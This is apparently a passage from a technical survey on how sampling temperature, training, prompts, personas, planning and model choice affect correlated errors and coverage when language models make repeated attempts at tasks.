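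The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with the number of attempts, because the number of attempts changes which tasks affect the score most. In an example from Jeong, half of the tasks are easy, with a success rate per attempt of θ = 0.60 − 0.30T, and half are hard, with θ = 0.25 + 0.15T, for temperatures from 0 to 1. The best temperature is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten, because with more attempts nearly all the easy tasks are solved even at higher temperatures. For an OpenAI code model from 2021, the best temperature similarly rose from about 0.2 for one attempt to 0.8 for a hundred. *CarBoN* (2025) also reports higher optimal temperatures for harder problems and larger numbers of attempts. However, Jeong also constructs a mixture of tasks in which the best temperature falls as the number of attempts grows.

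### Experiments with temperature

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, gave four small Qwen3 models 1,024 attempts per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and one attempt at temperature zero. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy hardly changed over this range. But some hard questions had correct attempts at one temperature and none at another. Pooling all the temperatures raised coverage by an average of 7.3 percentage points compared with 1,024 attempts at 0.6 alone.

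There were also about twelve times as many pooled attempts. Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison using Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics contest. Going from 1,024 to 13,312 attempts at one temperature solved no more problems once they excluded lucky guesses, whereas spreading attempts over different temperatures solved two more. Chance could explain some of this small difference. In their main example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. Even if its true success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would be about a one in seven chance that it failed every attempt at 0.9.

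A larger experiment suggests that mixing temperatures adds little. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They usually drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, up to 4.2. For almost every question, θ had a single peak, at temperature zero or higher, and then fell towards zero as the temperature rose. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts.

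The reason is that a mixture runs many of each question's attempts at the wrong temperature. Suppose two hard questions have different best temperatures, each with θ = 1% at its own and almost 0 at the other's. With 100 attempts per question, splitting them evenly between the two temperatures gives a coverage of 39%. A compromise temperature with θ = 0.6% on both questions gives 45%, and one with θ = 0.4% gives 33%. In general, the split gives higher coverage only if the compromise lowers θ to less than half of its best value. Orly and colleagues found that such a large drop is uncommon even for hard questions.

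Another way to get variety is to deliberately make the attempts differ from each other, so that they are no longer independent given the task. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that write a passage by refining all of it at once. In three of four test settings, single attempts became less accurate, but coverage was higher from two attempts onwards, and the gain kept growing up to ten. On a mathematics benchmark, coverage with ten attempts rose by 4.6 percentage points in one setting, although voting benefited little from this.

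### Different words, different methods, different errors

Two attempts can differ in their wording, method or errors, and a difference of one kind doesn't imply the others. Many of the coding agents' missile-defence programs contained the same mistake, even though they were written in three programming languages. Attempts can also use different methods and still fail together. For example, one might simulate a process and the other solve an equation, but both misread "at least five" as "more than five". Or two attempts can use the same method but differ in their errors, as when only one drops a minus sign. Wording and method don't directly affect coverage or a vote.

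Randomness in wording may hardly affect the output when it is a short verdict. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models check facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to common misconceptions. Each model judged every item three times at temperature 0.7. The median correlation between two judgments by the same model was 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of the three judgments reduced their measure of loss by only 0.001 on average.

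These correlations are between hidden scores assumed to lie behind each yes-or-no vote, so they are not directly comparable with φ. If each of two votes is equally likely to be yes or no, a hidden correlation of 0.84 corresponds to a φ of about 0.63. That is still high, and it fits Nitarach's observation that the same model with the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes regardless of the seed. Open-ended problems leave more room for variety. MATH-500, for example, had about 13 effective answers per problem.

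### How training narrows a model's outputs

A model trained only to predict text imitates many writers, good and bad. Developers then give it further training, called post-training, which usually makes its outputs more alike. One form is preference tuning, which trains the model to produce answers that people rate more highly. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have long observed that preference tuning reduces variety.

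A standard formula shows how strong the effect can be. Developers typically reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from its original probabilities, with a penalty weight β. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers start out equally likely, β is 0.05 and one answer's reward is 0.2 higher, that answer becomes e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as the other, and the even split between them becomes about 98% to 2%.

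Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a verifier instead of people's preferences. The model attempts mathematics or programming problems, and training makes correct attempts more likely. Under the ideal formula, this could never reduce coverage, because the odds of a correct answer would rise by the same factor on every problem. But actual training uses only a few attempts per problem, and what the model learns from one problem changes its behaviour on others, so θ can fall on some problems while the average rises.

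Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a debate about whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They compared trained models with their base models, the versions from before this training, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses didn't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard school problems and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the training had made solutions the base model could already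 produce more likely, without adding new ones.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Some of the reported crossovers may be noise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one passed a test for beating its base model at small N and losing to it at large N, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for testing several models. Limits on answer length also distort the comparison, because base models tend to write longer answers. One base model hit a limit of about 8,000 tokens in 31% of attempts, while its trained version hit it in 12%. This hid a crossover that became statistically clear only when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

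Yang did find real crossovers under better conditions. On 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. In a controlled experiment with another 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

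The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve but on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. On average, training improved results on the hard problems too. The base model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. A few such failures have little effect on single-attempt success but greatly reduce coverage. If θ, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, falls from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%.

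Chen, Zheng and colleagues blame training that goes on too long. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. If one of the eight attempts at a problem succeeds, this suggests a θ of about 1/8, at which 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Further training on that problem can't improve coverage, but it still narrows the model's outputs.

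They also found that the trained model solved some problems the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, although it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved. A fall in total coverage therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

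*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem to reconcile the conflicting results. If training does damage among the hardest problems that the base model can still solve, the base model must overtake the trained one at large N. Otherwise it need not. This fits the earlier result that tasks with θ below about 1/N determine coverage after N attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved, but describes a growing consensus that training sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability. The models in these experiments are small by the standards of December 2026, so it remains unclear how much coverage, if any, the strongest current models have lost.

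Developers can train models directly for coverage. The rate at which coverage rises with θ is N(1 − θ)^(N−1). With N = 1, this rate is the same for every task. With N = 8, an improvement on a task with θ = 0.01 counts about 120 times as much as the same improvement on a task with θ = 0.5. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained models on such an objective and, according to Jeong, found that aiming for larger N shifts training towards harder problems. According to other work that Jeong cites, this can conflict with single-attempt accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead estimate how much each problem could still add to coverage and concentrate training on the problems that could add the most, which improved average coverage over a wide range of N.

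All these methods have difficulty with problems on which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems provide no successful reasoning to reinforce. Training may still help by making the wrong answers less likely, which is presumably how training on problems with no successes raised coverage.

### Early splits in long agent runs

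An agent's run may include hundreds of decisions, and each one changes what the model reads before the next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B worked on the same Django issue at a temperature of zero. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and solved the issue. In the runs the researchers analysed, the first difference always came within the first 1% of the text.

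However, runs that differ in wording can still follow the same plan. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares actions instead of words, using ten runs of four models on each of 100 tasks. The runs had diverged by the second step on only 18.8% of tasks, though the figure was 50.5% for a Llama model, so many runs open with the same plan. Agreement at the second step predicted whether the majority answer was right little better than chance. For the tool-using agents in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps, and ambiguous tasks produced the most variation.

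Repeated runs do produce very different outcomes on some tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. This task was chosen to illustrate variation, and the paper reports less variation on simpler tasks that involve a single application.

Over a whole benchmark, attempts still tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks despite this variation, because some tasks are harder than others. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified issues per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every attempt had an independent 34.4% chance of solving each issue, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%.

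### Sixty-four attempts at every question

Mustahsan and colleagues also tested agents on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. They ran 64 attempts per question on both GAIA and FRAMES. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

The intraclass correlation ρ and the average success rate s also determine the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure. The probability that one attempt fails and the next succeeds is s(1 − s)(1 − ρ). Dividing by the probability that the first attempt fails, 1 − s, gives s(1 − ρ). The last column of the table applies this formula to two systems with web search, both much weaker than the agents of December 2026.

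| System and questions | Success rate | Intraclass correlation | Retry succeeds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 10% |
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 8% |
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 5% |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 17% |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 1 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 14% |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 2 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 14% |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 16% |
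| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 39% |

The stronger model had the higher correlation on GAIA and the lower one on FRAMES, so greater ability doesn't make attempts consistently more or less alike. Retries aren't always useful even when correlation is low. GPT-4o had the lowest correlation on the hardest GAIA questions, but it so rarely answered them correctly that a retry seldom helped. Slow servers and inconsistent grading may also have added to the run-to-run variation, because Mustahsan and colleagues counted attempts that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong and used another language model to grade the answers.

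In a more recent study, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave research agents built on three Qwen3.5 models four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images with the help of a specialist model. They ran each of 432 configurations five times per task, for 8,640 runs in total. The configurations differed in the model, the time limit, the instructions and other settings. On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own model, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, even after excluding runs that did no better than a trivial answer. This figure isn't one minus an intraclass correlation across tasks, because the study compared configurations rather than tasks of different difficulty.

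Repeated runs varied more on some tasks than on others. On a DNA sequence classification task, almost all finished runs beat the trivial score, and repeated runs had similar results. On the galaxy task, more than half of the finished runs failed to beat the trivial score, and runs of the same configuration often disagreed about whether they did. Configurations with higher scores also varied less. Giving the agents more information about the task improved scores more than using a larger model or allowing more time, so improving poor instructions may help more than making another attempt with them.

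### A second guess by the same person

People who guess twice have a similar problem. *Measuring the Crowd Within* (Vul and Pashler, 2008) asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Some made a second, different guess immediately, and the others did so three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But an immediate second guess improved accuracy only about a tenth as much as a guess by another person, and one made three weeks later improved it about a third as much.

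The delay probably helped because people had partly forgotten their first guess. A model starts each separate attempt with no record of the others, so a delay would not help.

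## Do different prompts, strategies or personas change which tasks fail?

Repeated attempts with one model and one prompt all have the same success rate θ on a given task. A different prompt can change θ, so developers often vary the prompt between attempts. They may reword the question, show different worked examples, assign each attempt a solution strategy or a persona, or have the model plan several approaches before it starts.

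In Littlewood and Miller's terms, each prompt is a method with its own pattern of hard tasks. If a task has θ = 0 with prompt A and θ = 0.2 with prompt B, a hundred more attempts with A will all fail, while ten attempts with B have an 89% chance of at least one success. But if a new prompt changes only the style of the answers, θ stays the same on every task, and failures overlap as much as before.

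### Rewording and worked examples

Rewording a question can change errors caused by misreading it, but can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. For example, a model asked whether a shop that is "open until Friday" is open on Friday may settle on either reading, and clearer wording can change its answer.

*Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) tested having a model answer several interpretations of the same question and then taking a vote among its answers. On three benchmarks, the vote was usually close to or better than the best single interpretation, which is useful because nobody knows beforehand which interpretation will be best.

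Worked examples can change a model's errors by shifting the standard it applies, such as how harsh a three-star review should sound. In *Stable LLM Ensemble*, Niimi (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct guess the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews. The model made five guesses per review, each with a different example, and the median was the final answer. The examples were either random or "representative". To choose the representative ones, Niimi grouped the available reviews by meaning and took the most central review from each group.

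| Examples and temperature | Average accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.8 | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Representative, 0.8 | 70.7% | 71.4% |
| Random, 1.5 | 66.2% | 71.8% |
| Representative, 1.5 | 61.0% | 76.2% |

Representative examples helped only at the higher temperature, where single attempts were least accurate. One of those five attempts was right 27.5% of the time, but the median of five guesses can still be right when one is wrong. The best of the five was right 75.6% of the time, almost as often as the median. Niimi tested only one set of five examples of each kind, and each example always had the same random seed, so this interaction between examples and temperature may not hold for other examples.

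### The price of a weaker strategy

An assigned strategy can change errors more directly. For example, working backwards from the goal may avoid a false step that most forward solutions contain. But a strategy that suits the problem badly makes individual attempts less accurate, which can lower the accuracy of a vote by more than the reduced correlation raises it.

A vote of three on a two-option question shows the trade-off. Suppose θ follows the beta distribution of the earlier beta-binomial model, with mean s and error correlation ρ. The majority is right with probability 3θ² − 2θ³ on a given task. Averaged over all tasks, this is

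s + s(1 − s)(2s − 1) × (1 − ρ)²/(1 + ρ).

The first term is the accuracy of a single attempt and the second is what the vote adds.

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 70% | 71.4% | 73.2% |
| s = 65% | 66.1% | 67.6% |

At 70% accuracy per attempt, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the accuracy of a three-attempt vote by 1.8 percentage points. If the new strategies also lower per-attempt accuracy to 65%, the vote's accuracy falls 3.8 points below its original level. The change breaks even if per-attempt accuracy falls to about 68.4%. At 65%, even removing the correlation entirely would only raise the vote's accuracy to 71.8%, barely above its original level. The model assumes that all three attempts have the same θ on each task, so it is only a rough guide when their strategies differ.

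### A prompt mixer in a mathematics contest

Nitarach tested assigned strategies in the mathematics contest mentioned earlier, AIMO 3, which had 50 olympiad-level problems and a limit of five hours on one graphics processor. The eight attempts that gpt-oss-120b made at each problem ran at a temperature of 1 and could use Python code. Once four attempts agreed, the system cancelled the rest. The original prompt asked for step-by-step exploration, planning and checking. Nitarach's "Diverse Prompt Mixer" replaced some of its eight copies with three other prompts:

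- "Small cases" told the model to try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, guess the pattern and prove it.
- "Work backwards" told it to list the constraints, narrow the search and construct a solution.
- "Classify" told it to identify the type of problem and apply the standard techniques.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 8 original (21 runs) | 39.3 on average |
| 5 original, 1 of each other prompt | 40 |
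| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| 8 small cases | 37 |
| 8 work backwards | 39 |
| 8 classify | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that more diversity made the results worse, but each mix had only one run, and scores with the original prompt ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A single run can be misleading. For example, another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34. The experiment makes a large benefit from mixing unlikely, but it can't rule out a small gain or loss.

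One of the two reasons Nitarach gives for the failure is that a temperature of 1 had already made the attempts practically uncorrelated. The evidence is 19 correlations within single problems, all between −0.50 and −0.07, but these are the uninformative values described in the first section. Nitarach also tried the equal mix at a temperature of 0.5, where different prompts should matter more. It scored 36, while the original prompt scored 38 at the same temperature, again with one run each.

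The other reason, that the new prompts were weaker, has better support. If each mix had scored the weighted average of its prompts' scores, the three mixes would have scored 38.6, 38.2 and 37.8. They scored 40, 40 and 38. Mixing may therefore have helped slightly, with the weaker prompts cancelling most of the gain, although these differences are within the normal variation between runs.

The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. With eight attempts for each model, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 over three runs, 8.3 points below gpt-oss-120b. Nitarach estimates that prompts change the score by about two points in either direction. Giving the smaller model 32 attempts lowered its score to 26, because each attempt had less time.

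The contest's organisers found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45 or 46 of the problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 at least once in 100 attempts. The model could therefore solve almost every problem without special strategies, and choosing the right answer from its attempts was harder.

Asking for several strategies within a single attempt can also reduce the number of problems a model solves. *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Strategy Diversity in LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compared this with asking for one solution to each of 80 problems. A Claude model solved eight problems only when asked for one solution and one problem only when asked for several, even though a problem counted as solved if any of the strategies was correct. Models from three other developers showed no clear difference, but none of the four models had much room to improve, since each solved more than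 95% of the problems when asked for one solution.

### Eight templates on twelve benchmarks

In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured on a larger scale how prompts affect error correlation. They tested five older models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. Each model made eight attempts per question, using either one standard prompt or eight different templates. The mathematics templates included setting up equations, estimating first, working backwards and explaining the solution as if to a student.

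The templates lowered the error correlation in 55 of the 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% of its original value on average. The drop was statistically clear in 37 combinations, and one combination had a statistically clear rise. The other 22 had no statistically clear change in either direction.

Yu and colleagues found no relationship between how much templates matter and how many different answers are possible, even though attempts have more room to differ when there are more possible answers.

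| Benchmark | Possible answers | Average change in error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | any number | −33.6% |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | four options | −20.5% |
| TriviaQA, trivia | open text | −20.3% |
| BoolQ, reading comprehension | yes or no | −16.9% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | mostly numbers | −7.9% |
| WinoGrande, sentence completion | two options | +6.9% |

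The two mathematics benchmarks have similar answer formats but very different results. The templates also had about as much effect on four-option questions as on open-ended trivia. The rise on WinoGrande comes from the smallest model, which was only guessing. The templates pushed it towards the second option, which it chose 77% of the time, so its errors coincided more often.

The lower correlations hardly improved the votes. Across six subject areas, the average change in the accuracy of an eight-attempt vote ranged from −1.9 to +0.8 percentage points. By the Kish formula, eight attempts became worth only 0.29 more independent attempts on average. (Yu and colleagues counted a vote as correct only if more than half of the answers were right, with half credit for ties, so their votes couldn't benefit from wrong answers scattering.)

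Part of the fall in correlation may come from random mistakes rather than useful diversity. On GSM8K, the templates lowered Qwen2.5-7B's error correlation from 0.59 to 0.31, but they also lowered its average accuracy from 79.2% to 70.7%. Random mistakes that reduced accuracy by that much would alone have lowered the correlation to about 0.37. Voted accuracy fell by only one to two points, which fits this explanation because a vote can correct most random mistakes.

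The same model's results were very different on DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic. Its error correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.43, and its voting accuracy rose from 54.6% to more than 69%. But the templates also raised its single-attempt accuracy from 56.0% to 64.8%, so some or all of the voting gain may come from better prompts rather than varied ones.

Separating the two explanations requires comparing a mix of prompts with the best single prompt run the same number of times. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) makes this comparison for models that check proofs. Twelve prompts, each aimed at different aspects of correctness, were more accurate together than twelve runs of the best one. This held on average for Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, even though the researchers gave the repeated prompt an advantage by choosing its voting threshold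 after seeing the results. Merging all twelve prompts into one long prompt was little or no better than using a basic prompt.

The results may differ from those of the mathematics contest because the tasks differ. A strategy for solving a problem works only if every step is right, but a checking prompt can be useful if it catches one kind of error that the other prompts miss.

### Personas

A persona could change which errors a model makes if it leads the model to use different knowledge or standards, as when a model told to act as a lawyer looks for exceptions to a rule. It could also change only the tone. Tests of how personas affect accuracy have produced mixed results.

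*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Expert personas tailored to the individual question helped more than general ones.

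But persona details unrelated to expertise can also change which tasks fail. The researchers gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours and compared the worst result in each set with the result without a persona. The difference was significant on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas consistently lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. In a separate test of open-ended answers, expert personas improved writing and information extraction but made coding worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions and recall facts less well. They haven't shown this directly, but it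 would explain why the longer persona lowered accuracy more. Length may also explain part of the difference from the results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, whose personas were usually a single sentence.

Neither study measured whether attempts with different personas fail on different tasks. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, using 31 personas that judged which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen were "practitioners", such as a literary critic or a psychologist, and thirteen were lay people, such as a taxi driver or a nurse.

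| | Practitioners | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one persona | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| Accuracy of the vote | 76.0% | 75.3% |

Here, the lower correlation slightly outweighed the lower accuracy. The three-vote formula gives the two groups almost equal results, 73.3% and 73.5%, but correlation matters more in larger votes. The advantage is only 0.7 percentage points, or between one and two of the 200 test items. The comparison is between two kinds of persona, so it doesn't show that either beats an ordinary prompt repeated the same number of times.

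Selecting the best personas didn't help on new stories. A team of eight chosen for its results on the 200 items scored 82.0% on them but 70.5% on 400 new ones, about the same as a vote of all the personas.

Newer models can also keep making many of the same errors when assigned different roles. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three GPT-5.5 Chat agents acted as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert to judge whether evidence supported a claim. Their errors were strongly correlated, and the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong with every version of the role prompts. However, the agents also read each other's arguments, so their attempts were not fully independent.

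### Planning before writing code

Planning can change errors when a program's success depends on the approach chosen. Wang, Cassano and colleagues tested this in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), using GPT-4o-mini on 75 programming problems that it solved only some of the time. The model wrote five solution sketches for each problem and then 25 programs from each sketch. For most sketches, nearly all the programs passed or nearly all failed.

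Writing many programs from one sketch is therefore wasteful. Suppose a sketch is right 10% of the time and a right sketch always leads to a working program. Then 25 programs from one sketch have a 10% chance of including a success, while writing one program from each of 25 separate sketches raises that chance to 93%.

Their method, PlanSearch, deliberately produces different sketches. The model first writes several observations about the problem, such as "the order of the items doesn't matter". It then receives different combinations of one or two observations and derives further ones from them. From each resulting set, it writes a solution sketch, criticises that sketch and writes an alternative. Finally, it turns every sketch into code.

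The table shows coverage on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, with models that are now obsolete.

| Model | One ordinary attempt | 200 ordinary attempts | 200 PlanSearch attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

PlanSearch probably helps by making rare approaches more common, which raises θ on problems where the model's usual approach is wrong. But it also makes the usual approach less common on problems where that approach is right. For several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single PlanSearch attempt was less likely to succeed than an ordinary one. PlanSearch also uses more computation per attempt, but Wang and colleagues found that it still performed better at equal computation if the budget was large enough.

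The gain almost disappeared for o1-mini, the only model in the table that reasoned at length before answering. It also solved nearly every problem, so the result doesn't show how much explicit planning would help current reasoning models on harder tasks.

Planning helps less reliably when a vote chooses the answer. *GuidedSampling* (2025) describes a later method in which a model lists concepts that might be useful and then bases each attempt on one of them. In eight tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, voting on these attempts was more accurate than voting on ordinary repeated attempts in three, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. Average accuracy still rose from 32.8% to 35.9% because two of the gains were large. On one competition mathematics benchmark, voted accuracy rose by 13 points for one model and fell by 7 for the other.

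## How alike are the errors of different models?

Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's training, so gaps in its knowledge remain. A model from another developer may have different gaps, and if it does, attempts by the two models should fail together less often than two attempts by the same model. In a test by Chen on MMLU-Pro questions, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, while the correlation across six different models of similar accuracy averaged 0.42. Changing the model lowers the correlation much more than changing the prompt usually does, but at 0.42 the errors are still far from independent.

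### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models, all weaker than the best models of December 2026. Most of the data come from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HELM and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

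| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042, with four options | 12,032, mostly with ten options |
| Same wrong option, if chosen at random | 33% | 12.7% |
| Same wrong option, measured | 60% | 42.3% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

This measure shows which wrong answers coincide, not how often both models fail, but the paper's other averages allow a rough estimate of that. Two typical HELM models from different companies both fail on about 16% of questions, compared with 8% if their failures were independent. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.4, and the same calculation gives about 0.45 for Hugging Face.

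In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating enters both models' errors.

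Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often two models choose the same wrong option.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 |
| Difference in size larger by one standard deviation | no data | −2.2 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 | +5.0 |
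| Both models one standard deviation less accurate than average | −8.3 | −0.4 |

Sharing a company or architecture explains only a small part of the overlap. On Hugging Face, two average models that share neither still choose the same wrong option 40% of the time. The regression treats 60,726 pairs of only 349 models as independent observations, so its results are less certain than its very small standard errors suggest.

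Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

In a hiring simulation, each of 20 firms used a different model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every shared rejection was necessarily an error.

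### A measure that uses probabilities

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that also takes into account how sure each model is. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. Imagine that each model picks an answer at random, using the probabilities it assigns to the options. If these are p₁(o) and p₂(o) for option o, both models pick the same answer with probability

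Σ p₁(o)p₂(o),

summed over the options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, A.

The expected agreement, C, is what two independent models would reach if they were equally good and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer, and let every question have k options. Then

C = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)/(k − 1), and CAPA = (A − C)/(1 − C).

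For example, if m₁ is 0.7, m₂ is 0.6 and there are four options, C is 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.46. An observed agreement of 0.60 then gives a CAPA of 0.14/0.54, or 0.26. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Unlike κ for right-or-wrong results, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects.

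Part of that rise could come from confidence, because CAPA is higher when models are more confident in their answers. Suppose a model gives its favourite of four options a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, and its favourite is right 70% of the time. Its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0.26. If it gave the same favourites a probability of 100%, CAPA would be 1. However, Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

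Similar errors also make models less reliable as verifiers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without a reference solution. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a shared wrong answer counted as correct.

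### Does the overlap really rise with accuracy?

Some of the rise in agreement has simpler causes than shared misconceptions. For example, weak models often guess, and guesses coincide only by chance, so agreement should rise as models stop guessing.

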